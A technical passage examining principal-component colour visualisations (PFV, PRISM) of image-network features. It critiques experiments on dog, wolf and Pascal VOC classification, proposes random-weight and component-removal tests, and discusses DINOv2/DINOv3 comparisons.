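Bakken and colleagues tested error finding on dog breeds, for which VGG16 should have good features because it was trained on ImageNet. They ran a handful of new photographs of English springer spaniels through the network and selected the ones it misclassified, all of which showed dogs in water. The errors could have come from the water, from hidden body parts or from something else.

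They combined each misclassified photograph with six correctly classified ones, three of springers and three of the class that VGG16 wrongly chose. After running PFV on the batch, they plotted the amount of red, green and blue in the foreground of each colour image. A colour that is strong in the correctly classified springers but weak in the misclassified photograph suggests a missing feature, while a colour that the misclassified photograph shares only with the wrongly chosen class suggests a misleading one. The user then looks for that colour in the image to see which part of the dog it covers.

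VGG16 misclassified one springer as a goose with a probability of 86%. In the colour image, the dog's head was red, as in the correctly classified springers, but the rest of its body lacked their red and had a strong green component, as in the geese. VGG16 misclassified another springer as a Sussex spaniel, a breed without white fur, with a probability of 40%. The correctly classified springers had strong green on the white fur at the front, but this dog did not. Red and green mean different things in the two examples because each batch had its own principal components.

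Bakken and colleagues conclude that both errors most likely occurred because water hid parts of the dogs' bodies. This is plausible for the Sussex spaniel error, because a springer looks more like a Sussex spaniel when its white fur is under water. The goose error is harder to explain this way. Geese are often photographed on water, so the green component may represent a body surrounded by water and have little to do with missing legs. Every misclassified photograph showed a dog in water, so these photographs alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

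A photograph of a springer standing in shallow water would test the effect of water with the whole body visible, and one of a springer in tall grass would test the effect of hidden legs without water. The user could also cover the chest of a correctly classified springer with a plain patch and see whether VGG16's classification changes. Bakken and colleagues report no such test.

Activation weighting could also explain part of the missing red, because wet fur and water may have less texture than dry fur. Comparing the unweighted scores would show whether it does.

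With only three reference photographs per class, a component can also appear to separate springers from geese by chance. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six photographs get the highest average scores, and two of these separate the classes completely, so a component unrelated to the difference between the classes has a 10% chance of appearing to separate them. If three such components order the photographs independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 27%. With six photographs of each class, this chance falls below 1%.

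A user who has more reference photographs can also replace the visual comparison of colour distributions with a number. With $m_i$ as the average score on component $i$ over the animal's positions,

$$r_i=\frac{m_i^{\text{failed}}-m_i^{\text{true}}}{m_i^{\text{mistaken}}-m_i^{\text{true}}}$$

is 0 if the failed photograph matches its true class on that component and 1 if it matches the mistaken class. If springers average 3, geese −1 and the failed photograph 0, the result is 0.75, so the dog is closer to the geese. The number is useful only for components that clearly separate the two classes, because otherwise the denominator is close to zero. It also makes sense to calculate it separately for the head and the body, which gave opposite results in the goose example.

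The comparison with correct photographs is the most useful part of this procedure. A saliency map for "goose" could show which region supported the wrong answer, but not that the white fur of a typical springer was missing. PFV can suggest that the missing fur contributed to the error, but the user then has to test this by changing the photograph.

### Predicting performance on new classes

Transfer learning means reusing a network trained on one collection of images for a different task. A common approach is to keep the convolutional layers fixed and train only a new final layer, which needs far fewer labelled images than training a whole network. This works well only if the existing features distinguish the new classes. Bakken and colleagues used PFV to judge, before any retraining, whether VGG16's features distinguish the classes in a new collection, Pascal VOC.

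They began with one random photograph from each of its 20 classes. The animals had similar colours, and vehicles and bicycles had different ones. Chairs, sofas and potted plants produced only weak colours. In the photograph of a dining table, the colours were mainly on the objects on the table.

A second batch, made to look at the animals more closely, had four random photographs each of dogs, cats, cows, horses and sheep. Cats and dogs were now more clearly separated from the other animals, while cows, horses and sheep still looked alike. One dog and one cat did not match the rest of their classes, perhaps because they were difficult examples or unusual breeds.

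From these two batches, Bakken and colleagues predicted that a retrained VGG16 would rarely confuse cats with dogs, would more often confuse horses, cows and sheep with one another, and would do poorly on chairs, dining tables and sofas. They then retrained the final fully connected layer, which combines all its inputs into one score per class, on photographs that each contained a single class. These are the resulting percentages for the animals:

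| | Cat | Cow | Dog | Horse | Sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 95 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cow | 0 | 86 | 0.26 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Dog | 5.5 | 1.6 | 91 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Horse | 0 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 82 | 2.3 |
| Sheep | 0.24 | 11 | 0.79 | 1.5 | 83 |

The percentages must be shares of each row's total, because no row adds up to more than 100 but the cow column adds up to 107.5. In such tables, each row normally stands for a true class and each column for the network's answer. On this reading, VGG16 recognised 83% of the sheep and mistook 11% of them for cows. If the rows were the network's answers, 11% of the photographs it called sheep would show cows. The comparison between pairs of animals below uses the errors in both directions, so it doesn't depend on which reading is right.

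Averaged over the two directions, the confusion was 9.0% between cows and sheep and 7.2% between cows and horses, as predicted. It was 4.1% between cats and dogs, but only 1.9% between horses and sheep, which were predicted to be harder to tell apart than cats and dogs. It was below 1% for every pair of a cat or dog with a cow, horse or sheep.

The colours correctly separated cats and dogs from farm animals but were less reliable within those groups. The prediction partly went beyond what the image showed, because cats and dogs can both differ from cows without differing from each other. The result for horses and sheep shows that similar colours can hide a difference. The final layer of VGG16 receives 4,096 numbers per photograph and can use distinctions that three components leave out.

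For the household classes, the percentages were as follows:

| | Chair | Table | Plant | Sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 73 | 0 | 4.5 | 19 |
| Table | 1.2 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Plant | 3.5 | 0 | 82 | 0 |
| Sofa | 7.1 | 7.7 | 3 | 73 |

Dining tables, sofas and chairs were the three worst of all 20 classes. This is the experiment's most impressive prediction, because three classes chosen at random would have a 1 in 1,140 chance of being the worst three.

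But potted plants also had weak colours, and they reached 82%, the same as horses, whose colours were not weak. Bakken and colleagues mention the plants when they describe the colours but leave them out of their prediction without giving a reason. A prediction based only on weak colours would have included plants and might have left out dining tables, whose photograph had stronger colours, but on the wrong objects.

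The errors on tables suggest that the colours on the tableware did point to a problem. If the rows are the true classes, VGG16 gave the right answer for 54% of the tables and confused only 1.2% with chairs, plants or sofas, so it must have assigned almost 45% to the other 16 classes. Pascal VOC has a class for bottles, so VGG16 may have classified some of these photographs by an object on the table. Checking the misclassified photographs would show whether it did.

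PFV did not reveal the largest confusion in either table, the 19% between chairs and sofas. A batch of furniture might have revealed it. *Principal Feature Visualisation in Convolutional Neural Networks Supplementary Material* (Bakken, Kvam and colleagues, 2020) shows a batch of chairs, sofas and dining tables, three other batches of three classes each, and three more batches of all 20 classes. It does not interpret the colours or compare them with the errors. The extra batches of 20 would be useful for checking whether the same classes look weak in different photographs.

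The main experiment doesn't compare PFV with simpler ways of predicting the result. ImageNet has 120 dog breeds but only a few categories for horses, cattle and sheep, so someone who had read the category list could have made much the same prediction about the animals. Chairs and sofas also look alike, and tableware often covers tables. A stronger test would collect written predictions from people who have seen the colour images and from people who have seen only the photographs, and compare both with the confusion matrix.

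Bakken and colleagues suggest that PFV can give an intuition for when pre-training will help and when it may fail. Their results show only which classes a pre-trained network recognises better than others. To find out whether pre-training helps with tables, they would have had to train another network without it, which might have recognised fewer than 54% of them.

If enough labelled images are available, retraining the final layer takes little computation, because the fixed layers have to process each photograph only once, and it measures the errors directly. PFV is therefore most useful before anyone has labelled the new collection, when a few example photographs of each class can show which classes may be hard to tell apart.

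### Looking for the difference between coyotes and timber wolves

Szandała and Maciejewski made their increasingly tight crops of a coyote and a timber wolf to find how VGG16 distinguishes the two species. The paws, tails and backs had similar colours, so they traced the difference in colour to the heads and then to the eyes. They concluded that the eyes contribute most to the distinction.

To test this, they swapped the eyes in the photographs of the wolf and the coyote. VGG16's top prediction for each photograph was still the original animal, but with much less confidence, and its second prediction was the animal whose eyes had been pasted in. Szandała and Maciejewski suggest that blending the eyes in more carefully might have had a stronger effect.

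This goes further than the spaniel example, because they changed the photograph and measured the network's response. But they swapped only the eyes, and a pasted patch creates unnatural edges that could lower the confidence wherever it is placed. The result would support their explanation better if swapping ears, or a patch of fur of the same size, had a clearly smaller effect. Pasting in the eyes of another wolf would show how much of the drop comes from the pasting itself.

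The second answer is weaker evidence than it may seem. Szandała chose these species for an earlier PRISM example because he had often found them confused with each other in his other research. A network that confuses them may well give "coyote" as its second answer for a wolf even without any changes. The relevant comparison is between the rise in the probability of "coyote" after the swap and its rise after a control swap.

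In Szandała's earlier example and in the software instructions, the main difference was in the mouth. The 2022 paper identifies the eyes instead, although it uses the same network. The photographs and the batches differ, so both descriptions of the colours may be correct, but the eyes and the mouth cannot both contribute most to the same distinction. Swapping the mouths in the same two photographs would have served as a control and also tested the earlier explanation.

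Cropping also leads to a small region almost regardless of the network. A user who always keeps the part with the largest difference in colour will end at some detail of the animal, even when the classifier uses the whole body. Each crop enlarges the remaining part, and a close-up of two eyes is very unlike most of the wolf photographs VGG16 learned from.

Szandała and Maciejewski argue that Grad-CAM would have made it much harder to find the eyes. But they show Grad-CAM maps only for the original photographs, while they applied PRISM to several rounds of crops. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same crops, ask people who don't know the answer to choose a part to swap, and measure how much each swap changes the network's probabilities.

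### Grouping classes by their colours

Comparing pairs of classes by hand takes a long time in a network with a thousand of them. Szandała and Maciejewski therefore tried to find similar classes automatically with a self-organising map, which they describe as a first draft. Such a map is a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers as long as the list that describes one image. For every image $x$, the method finds the cell $j^*$ with the most similar list and moves the lists of that cell and its neighbours closer to the image:

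$$w_j\leftarrow w_j+\alpha\,h(j,j^*)\,(x-w_j)$$

Here $w_j$ is the list in cell $j$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The factor $h$ is largest for the chosen cell and shrinks with distance from it on the grid. After many repetitions, similar images end up in the same cell or in nearby cells.

The list for each image records which of PRISM's reduced set of tints the image contains. Szandała and Maciejewski used these lists to map photographs of coyotes, grey foxes, timber wolves, Samoyeds and border collies. Coyotes lay close to timber wolves and grey foxes on the map, while Samoyeds and border collies were easy to separate from the rest. They concluded that the network could easily confuse coyotes with the other two wild species.

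The grouping is plausible, but they did not compare it with VGG16's errors. They could have done so without retraining, because VGG16 already classifies photographs into all five classes. Counting its errors, such as coyotes classified as foxes, would identify confusing pairs directly, provided the photographs have labels. Clustering would be more useful for unlabelled photographs or for a network that has not yet learned the classes.

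The wild species may also form a group simply because of their fur or the backgrounds in their photographs, neither of which necessarily leads to errors. Coyotes, grey foxes and timber wolves often have greyish-brown coats, while Samoyeds are white and border collies are usually black and white. People also tend to photograph wild animals in different places from pets. The tints come from only three components. Comparing this map with one made by clustering the average activations of all 512 channels would show whether PRISM adds anything.

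### Applications outside the original experiments

Most later accounts of PFV and PRISM come from the people who developed them. SINTEF's *Principal feature visualization*, a web page from the institute where Bakken and colleagues worked, repeats the claims about error finding and transfer without adding examples. It also says that PFV highlights the pixels that matter most for the network's output, which contradicts the original paper. *Explainable and data-efficient learning for visual guidance of autonomous agri-robots*, Bakken's 2021 doctoral thesis, presents the visualisation as one of its contributions. Szandała published another article on PRISM in *Information Sciences* in 2023, which would not be an independent replication either.

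No other research group appears to have repeated the spaniel, Pascal VOC or coyote experiments. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since the code for both methods is public and VGG16 is freely available.

Other researchers do use the general idea of displaying principal components of learned features. *Self-supervised representation learning for nerve fiber distribution patterns in 3D-PLI* applies it to brain tissue scans that use polarised light to measure the direction of nerve fibres. The researchers fitted PCA to a million randomly chosen voxels (three-dimensional pixels) from the feature maps, then projected the whole dataset onto the first nine components and displayed each as a separate image.

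The first component separated white matter, which consists mainly of nerve fibres, from grey matter, which contains most of the nerve cells. Within the grey matter, the second distinguished layers with many fibres running towards the surface from layers with many running parallel to it. The third highlighted the outermost layer of the cortex and some dense fibre bundles. Anatomists had described all these structures independently of the network, so comparing the components with them is a better check than a viewer's impression of a dog or a wolf. But the researchers interpreted the components after seeing them, and they claim only that the structures are anatomically plausible "in general terms".

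The nine components explained 64.2% of the variance, and each explained at least 2.8%. The first three therefore explained at most 47.4%, so a single three-colour image would have left out more than half of the variance. This result supports using PCA to explore what a network has learned, especially with more than three components. It does not show whether the images can explain an error or predict how well a network will perform on a new task.

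## Testing whether the image shows what the decision rests on

The colour images of the misclassified spaniels can explain the errors only if VGG16 used the differences they show. Bakken and colleagues are right that the colours have no direct connection to the classification, because the colours depend on how much the activations vary, not on how the later layers use them to classify the image. We therefore can't rely on SINTEF's claim that PFV highlights the most important pixels as evidence that VGG16 used those differences.

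### Variance and use in the decision

PFV uses activations from VGG16's convolutional layers and ignores the three fully connected layers that turn them into class scores. Replacing those three layers' weights with random numbers would make the network's answers meaningless but leave every PFV image unchanged.

A network that works properly can also depend on a component with little of the variance. Suppose that in the four-position example, a later layer subtracts the second channel from the first, giving 2, −2, 2 and −2 at the four positions. The first component, with 85.7% of the variance, separates positions 1 and 2 from positions 3 and 4, but the output takes the same two values in both pairs. The output depends only on the second component, which has 9.5% of the variance.

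For any output that is a weighted sum of the channels, with weights $w$, the value at position $p$ is

$$y_p=\bar{y}+\sum_i (w\cdot v_i)\,d_{p,i}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the output for average activations. Component $i$ therefore contributes $(w\cdot v_i)^2 s_i^2/(N-1)$ to the variance of the output. PCA determines $s_i$, but the factor $w\cdot v_i$ comes from the later layer and can be zero for the largest component. A component with a tenth of the first one's variance contributes more to the output if its factor is more than about 3.2 times as large.

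This can happen in trained networks too. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two independent properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It output both perfectly on new data, and its last layer used both in the same way. In the layer before, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. The leading principal components showed clear clusters for the easy property and almost no trace of the hard one.

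The gap was partly due to the order of learning, and it narrowed when the network learned the hard property first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes the original experiments, which included checks that the activations affected the outputs. The network in this example was not convolutional, but Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in convolutional networks.

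SINTEF's claim is still understandable. Training a classifier pushes its late layers to separate the classes, so a component with high variance in those layers is a reasonable candidate for something the network uses, though each candidate needs to be tested.

### The dog and the mushroom

In a photograph of a malamute beside a mushroom, from Szandała and Maciejewski, PRISM coloured the mushroom although VGG16 predicted only canine classes. This is a counterexample to the idea that PRISM colours only what the decision rests on. VGG16 has learned several classes of fungi, so its last convolutional layer is expected to represent the mushroom.

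In the software instructions, Szandała and Maciejewski go further and state that the mushroom has no impact on the classification. The list of top classes doesn't prove that, because the mushroom could have lowered the probability of "malamute" even if no fungus class appeared in the list. Covering the mushroom and classifying the photograph again would show whether it did.

Their remedy is to combine the colour image with a saliency map, which the software can do using Grad-CAM or contrastive excitation backpropagation. Multiplying the scores by the map makes the mushroom fade while the dog keeps its colours. But this brings back the drawbacks of saliency maps: the user must choose a class, Grad-CAM needs a backward pass for it, and regions irrelevant to that class disappear.

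Even then, the remaining colours may not matter to the decision. Suppose the class score in the four-position example is the average of the first channel minus the second. Grad-CAM then weights the channels in the proportion 1, −1 and 0, and after it sets negative sums to zero, its map is 2, 0, 2, 0. If the scaling turns zero scores grey, positions 2 and 4 become grey, while position 1 stays white and position 3 stays green. Positions 1 and 3 are the right ones to keep, but they contribute equally to the class score, so the difference between their colours is irrelevant to it.

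Weighting the components as well as the places would suit this purpose better. Multiplying each score by $w\cdot v_i$ gives that component's contribution to the output at that position. In the example, the second component contributes 2, −2, 2 and −2 at the four positions, and the other two contribute zero. Shown on a common scale, positions 1 and 3 then have the same colour. If the later layers don't compute a simple weighted sum, the gradient of the class score can replace $w$, but the result is then only an approximation for small changes.

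### Grad-CAM for individual principal components

Omae and Takahashi (2025), in *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers*, use Grad-CAM to explain a principal component instead of a class. Their method is for networks that apply PCA to the output of a fully connected layer and pass the component scores to a support vector machine (SVM), a separate type of classifier. A fully connected layer produces one list of numbers per photograph, so each component has a single score for the whole photograph and no map of its own.

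Omae and Takahashi's PCA-Grad-CAM calculates Grad-CAM's channel weights from a principal component's score instead of a class score. Ordinary Grad-CAM discards negative values, but both high and low scores on a component are meaningful, so they make one map of the regions that raise the score and another of those that lower it. In their photographs of aeroplanes, the sky strongly lowered the first component's score and the aeroplane raised the second's.

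These maps show what drives a component, but the component may have no effect on the class. A second method, SVM-Grad-CAM, therefore continues the calculation to the classifier's decision value. If the SVM is linear, this value is a weighted sum of the component scores, and the weights correspond to $w\cdot v_i$.

Applying PCA-Grad-CAM to PFV's own components would add little. A PFV score is a weighted sum of the activations at one position, with the entries of $v_i$ as weights, so PCA-Grad-CAM would recover those weights and reproduce the component's unweighted grey image, apart from a constant. It could be more useful for tracing a PFV component back to an earlier layer.

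### The random-weight test

Before asking whether the decision uses a component, it helps to check whether the image depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed making the same map with the trained network and with a copy that has random weights. If the two maps are alike, the method cannot help find faults in what the network learned.

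Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps even when all the weights were random. Some saliency maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no network. With another method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers. The signed values in the map no longer correlated with the original ones, but visual inspection alone would have missed this change.

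Later work shows that the test is less decisive than it first appeared. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues note that a map of pure noise does very well, because it resembles no other map. They also found that guided backpropagation, which fails the test, predicts the effect of blurring parts of a photograph better than plain gradients, which pass. The result also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which uses specially designed tasks, both methods pass. That paper still supports the basic requirement that an explanation should depend on the network.

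The result can also depend on the measure of similarity. In a test on 28 cases, *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between one method's maps before and after randomisation, which suggests that almost nothing changed. But the rank correlation was −0.163, and the top 10% of places overlapped by 10.9%, close to the roughly 10% expected by chance. Smooth maps with similar values everywhere have a high cosine similarity even if they highlight different places.

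Bakken and colleagues ran PFV on an untrained VGG16 with random weights and showed the results in one figure. They judged by eye that the images were very different from the trained network's and concluded that PFV is sensitive to the model. SINTEF describes the untrained network's output as scrambled.

This rules out the worst case, in which PFV produces the same image whatever the weights. But a difference in appearance is weak evidence, because the same scores can be shown as 48 different colour images. Images from two untrained networks with different random weights would probably look different too. The relevant test is whether the trained network's image differs from those of random networks in more than the arrangement of its colours.

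### How image edges survive random weights

The weighted image may also keep the outlines of the photograph when the weights are random. PFV's activation weighting adds up all the channels at each position, and this sum can locate objects without any training. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, computed it for the last layer of various networks, kept the positions above the average and drew a box around them. They counted a box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 50%. These are the percentages of correct boxes:

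| Network | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random | Birds, trained | Birds, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.9 | 48.2 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| ResNet-50, first layer only | 44.1 | 41.3 | 33.8 | 30.5 |
| VGG16 | – | 40.8 | – | 33.5 |

Drawing the box around the entire photograph would score 38.8% on ImageNet and 19.1% on the birds. Random VGG16 scores barely higher than this on ImageNet but clearly higher on the birds. The result for the first layer of ResNet-50 is the most relevant to PFV, which takes its weights from earlier layers than the one it decomposes.

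Cao and Wu suggest that backgrounds usually have less texture than objects, and that regions with less texture more often produce negative sums, which the network sets to zero. When they replaced the step that sets negative sums to zero in ResNet-50 with a smooth function that never gives zero, the random network's score on the birds fell from 41.8% to 22.6%, which supports their explanation.

A mathematical result also supports this. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) proves that, as the number of filters per layer grows, the output of a slightly modified random network approaches a fixed image. Each value in that image is proportional to the square root of a weighted sum of the squared pixel values around it, so the network outputs a blurred version of the photograph's brightness.

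In PFV, the colour scores may therefore be meaningless while the weights still follow the photograph. Suppose a random network gives a score of 3 to a patch of fur and −3 to the smooth wall behind it, and the total activity in the earlier layers is 20 at the fur and 2 at the wall. Multiplying each score by this activity gives 60 and −6, so the fur has a vivid colour and the wall is almost grey. A viewer would see the outline of the animal, although neither score reflects anything learned.

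Testing the two factors separately solves this. One test uses rank correlation to compare the activation map $A^b$ from the trained network with those from random networks. The other compares the unweighted scores. If only the activation maps are similar, the outlines in the weighted image are not evidence of learning, but the colours may be.

### Comparing the colours with simpler explanations

Comparing unweighted scores requires a measure that ignores the signs and order of the components. Let $U_a$ and $U_b$ be the first three columns of $U$ for two networks that have processed the same photographs. Their overlap is

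$$o=\frac{1}{3}\,\|U_a^{\top}U_b\|_F^2$$

The overlap is 1 if the two sets of three components span the same patterns over the positions, even if the individual components differ, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. For a batch of 1,176 positions, two random sets of three patterns would have an average overlap of 3/1,175, or about 0.003. But activations change smoothly across a photograph, so components from even unrelated networks will usually overlap more than this.

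Several random networks provide a better reference. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which tests explanations of graph-based models of the Earth system, uses five sets of random weights. It compares the trained model's explanation with the random ones, the random ones with one another, and both kinds with the input. The trained model's explanations resembled the random ones less than the random ones resembled each other. The same design would suit PFV. If the image from the trained VGG16 overlaps with those from random networks as much as those overlap with one another, its colours probably reflect the photograph and the network's structure more than the network's training.

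For the comparison with the input, a user can run PCA on the raw pixels. Cutting each photograph into squares of 16 by 16 pixels gives one row per position, with 768 red, green and blue values. The overlap formula then works without changes. A large overlap means that the colour image mostly repeats the brightness and colours of the photograph. Single pixels would be less informative, because three components of three colour values only rearrange the original colours.

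A user should also refit the components on other photographs of the same subjects. The network and its channels stay the same, so the overlap should be computed from the first three columns of $V$ instead of $U$. If the overlap is high but the individual components differ, the three-dimensional space is stable and only its division into red, green and blue has changed. If the overlap is low, an explanation based on one batch may not apply to the next. This is a real risk because PCA directions can vary a lot between subsets of data.

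### Removing a component

None of these comparisons shows that the decision uses a component. To test that, a user can remove the component from the activations and run the rest of the network. At every position, this means replacing $x_p$ with

$$x_p-d_{p,i}\,v_i$$

which sets the score on component $i$ to zero, the average, and leaves the other scores unchanged. In the four-position example, removing the first component changes the activations to (5, 3, 2), (3, 5, 0), (5, 3, 0) and (3, 5, 2). The first channel minus the second is still 2, −2, 2, −2. Removing the second component gives (7, 7, 2), (7, 7, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2), and the output is zero everywhere. The test thus identifies the component that the output uses, despite its small share of the variance.

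Any large disturbance may change a real network's output, so the test needs a control that disturbs the activations equally. One such control subtracts the first component's scores along a random direction $u$ of length one, which moves the activations at every position as far as removing the component does. Simply removing a random direction would be a less fair control, because in a layer with 512 channels a random direction accounts on average for only 1/512 of the variance, or 0.2%. The first component would then look important merely because removing it changes the activations more.

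```
fit the mean and component v on one set of photographs
for each photograph in another set:
    X = activations of the last convolutional layer   # 196 x 512
    d = (X - mean) · v                                # 196 scores
    before = class score from X
    removed = class score from X - d v
    for each of 99 random directions u:
        control = class score from X - d u
    rank |removed - before| among the 99 control changes
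```

If the component is no more important than a random direction, its change has about a 5% chance of being among the five largest of the 100. A user who checks three components against all 1,000 ImageNet classes makes 3,000 comparisons, and about 150 would pass that threshold by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this problem with 300 film-review sentences and a language model with random weights. Several principal components correlated with whether a review was positive, but only without a correction for the number of tests. It is therefore best to choose the component and class in advance or use a stricter threshold.

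Fitting and testing on different photographs also avoids a misleading result in networks such as ResNet-50, which average the last feature map over all positions before a single linear layer computes the class scores. If the components come from one photograph alone, the values along each component add up to zero over that photograph. Removing a component then doesn't change the average, so the class scores stay the same even if the network depends on that component to distinguish between photographs.

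A change in the output may not show that the network relied on the removed component. Subtraction may produce negative activations, which VGG16's later layers never received during training, and these may cause part of the change. Setting the negative values to zero avoids this but may restore some of the removed component. An unchanged output can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that removing one part of a network can have no effect when another compensates. Removing several components together, as well as separately, helps to detect this.

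Component removal complements experiments that change the photograph, such as swapping the eyes of the wolf and the coyote. Changing part of the photograph tests that region, but it alters everything the network represents there. Removing a component tests one direction in channel space. A user can also combine the two methods by changing one component's score in one region.

For the springer spaniel that VGG16 classified as a goose, this test would replace the green score on the dog's body with the average for the correctly classified springers. If the probability of "goose" fell far below 86%, and changes of the same size in random directions had little effect, the green component would be a likely cause of the error. If the probability barely changed, the dog's unusual green score alone would probably not explain the error.

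## Comparing networks by their colour images

Removing a component tests a single network, but most colour images in recent papers serve to introduce a new image model or compare it with older ones. These models are mostly vision transformers, whose patches correspond to positions in a convolutional layer.

### From DINOv2 to DINOv3

In 2023, Oquab and colleagues showed DINOv2's features as colour images in the first figure of their paper, with matching parts in matching colours. They also matched patches between pairs of images by distance in the full feature space, so these matches don't depend on the three components used for the colours. For example, a plane's wing matched a bird's wing. Both results rest on selected examples.

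The colour image suited DINOv2 well. The network learned without labels, so it has no class scores from which to make a saliency map.

DINOv3, the 2025 successor to DINOv2, has 6.7 billion parameters, against 1.1 billion for the largest DINOv2. Its paper also opens with colour images and later uses them to compare DINOv3 with DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and PEspatial on the same photographs. SigLIP 2 learned to match images with their captions, and PEspatial learned partly by imitating a segmentation network. The paper describes DINOv3's features as sharper, much less noisy and more coherent in meaning than those of the other three.

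### Picking one of 48 images

*DINOv3* reports exploring all 48 versions of each colour image and printing the "visually most compelling one". Few papers disclose such a choice, but it affects how a reader judges the networks.

The main effect is on contrast, because an edge stands out much more in green than in blue. The signs of the components also matter when two of them change over their full range at the same edge. If red and green rise together, luminance changes by 93% of that of white, but if one rises as the other falls, they partly cancel and the change is only 50%.

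The same effect can hide noise. If most of a network's speckle lies in one component, showing that component in blue makes the image look cleaner. *DINOv3* uses these images to support its claim of "much less noise", so separate grey images of the components would have been useful evidence. The paper also does not state who judged the versions in the search or whether the other three networks received equal care.

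The selection cannot change the scores, so an attractive version can make an existing boundary easier to see but cannot create one.

The choice of components gives much more freedom than the choice of colours. There are 120 ways to pick three of the first ten components, and with 48 versions of each, an author could choose from 5,760 images. In another figure, *DINOv3* shows the fifth to seventh components instead of the first three. There may be a good reason for this, such as showing finer distinctions, but a reader can't compare such an image with one made from another network's first three components.

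### What differs between two images besides the networks

Readers can't compare the colours themselves between two networks' images, because the networks' channels don't correspond. DINOv2's largest version has 1,536 numbers per patch and DINOv3's has 4,096, so the two can't share a basis. If a dog is red in both images, that is a coincidence or a deliberate choice of colours. Readers can still compare where the colours change.

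The three components may also explain different shares of the variance in the two networks. If they explain 60% in one and 25% in the other, the second image leaves out far more. It may look poorer because the second network spreads its information over more components, which is not a defect.

Networks can also differ in grid size. *DINOv3* gives all four networks a grid of 80 by 60 patches, so that no image looks sharper merely because it has more cells. But DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 use patches 16 pixels wide, while the other two use patches of 14 pixels. The paper therefore enlarges the photographs to 1280 by 960 pixels for the first pair and 1120 by 840 for the second, which gives the first pair about 31% more pixels. Photographs of equal size would have produced unequal grids, so neither choice removes the difference completely.

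*DINOv3* uses a better basis when it compares image sizes within a network. It fits PCA to the features of one photograph at 1792 by 1024 pixels, then projects the features from all other sizes onto the same components, so a change of colour reflects a change in the features. The colours of one small version, ViT-S+, stay stable from 896 by 512 to 3584 by 2048 pixels and drift outside that range. Those of the larger ViT-H+ stay stable at every size tested, up to 7168 by 4096.

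A colour image can also be smooth without the network having better features. If the scores of neighbouring patches contain independent noise, averaging each patch with its eight neighbours cuts the noise to a third. The image then looks more orderly, although the network has learned nothing new, and small objects may have disappeared. Some smooth images do reflect better features, so a comparison needs a measurement that distinguishes them from images smoothed only by averaging.

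*LocaLeJEPA* (2026), which proposes a new way to train networks without labels, is typical of current practice. Its first figure shows two ImageNet photographs, each with colour images from two vision transformers and a convolutional ResNet-50. According to the caption, all three networks show "coherent object–background structure". The problem of separate bases largely doesn't affect this claim, because it requires only that object and background differ in colour within each image. The claim is also weak, because even an untrained network might separate the two.

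The networks being compared can have grids of very different sizes. The transformers in *LocaLeJEPA* have one patch for every 8 by 8 pixels, while the last layer of a standard ResNet-50 has one position for every 32 by 32. For photographs of equal size, the transformer's grid has 16 times as many cells, which is enough to make its outlines look finer. The paper's main measured results are for classification, which doesn't test whether the features separate an object from its background.

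Training time can differ too. In *ReCoCo*, Gutiérrez, Zadtootaghaj and colleagues (2026) trained an existing network, iBOT, further with an additional objective that makes two crops of a photograph agree on what their shared region contains. They note that the extra training alone might explain part of any improvement, so for their small network they trained a control for the same 200 additional epochs (passes through the data) without the new objective.

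All the networks were tested on segmentation, which means labelling every part of a photograph. One test gives each patch the label of the most similar labelled patches and needs no further training. On Pascal VOC, the mean intersection over union across classes was 49.7% for iBOT, 51.0% for the control and 64.3% for the new network. Extra training thus accounts for 1.3 points of the 14.6-point gain. Colour images from before and after a change in training need the same control, or a reader may credit the new method with the effect of the additional epochs.

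### Defective patches

Colour images are good at revealing patches with abnormally large activations, a fault that Wang, Zhang and Salzmann studied in DINOv2 (*SINDER*, 2024). These patches appear as isolated spots of identical colour, often in plain areas such as the sky.

The researchers measured the length (the square root of the sum of squares) of each patch's activation vector. Over 500 ImageNet photographs, the length averaged 434.0 for defective patches and 57.6 for normal ones. The defective patches' vectors also had almost the same direction. The angle between two of them averaged 3.1 degrees within a photograph, compared with 72.8 degrees between patches in general. The average defective vectors of different photographs were only 5.5 degrees apart.

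Darcet and colleagues had earlier concluded that these patches store information about the whole photograph. Wang and colleagues disagree, because patches that hardly change from one photograph to another can contain little information about any of them. They trace the direction to the network's weights. Each layer acts roughly like a matrix that stretches one direction more than the others. After many layers, a patch vector that has drifted towards this direction is very long and points almost exactly along it. They predicted the direction closely from the weights alone for the layers after the twentieth.

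A few such patches can take over a principal component. Let $f$ be the fraction of defective patches, $d$ the distance between the averages of the two groups, and $\sigma^2$ the total variance of the normal patches over all components. As with the dogs and cats, the difference between the groups contributes $f(1-f)d^2$ to the variance. The normal patches contribute $(1-f)\sigma^2$, so the defects contribute more when

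$$f>\frac{\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

If every patch has the average length for its group and the defects are identical, $\sigma^2$ is at most $57.6^2$, or about 3,318, and $d$ is at least $434.0-57.6=376.4$. The threshold is then at most 2.3%, so 33 defective patches in a 37 by 37 grid are enough to outweigh everything else in the photograph.

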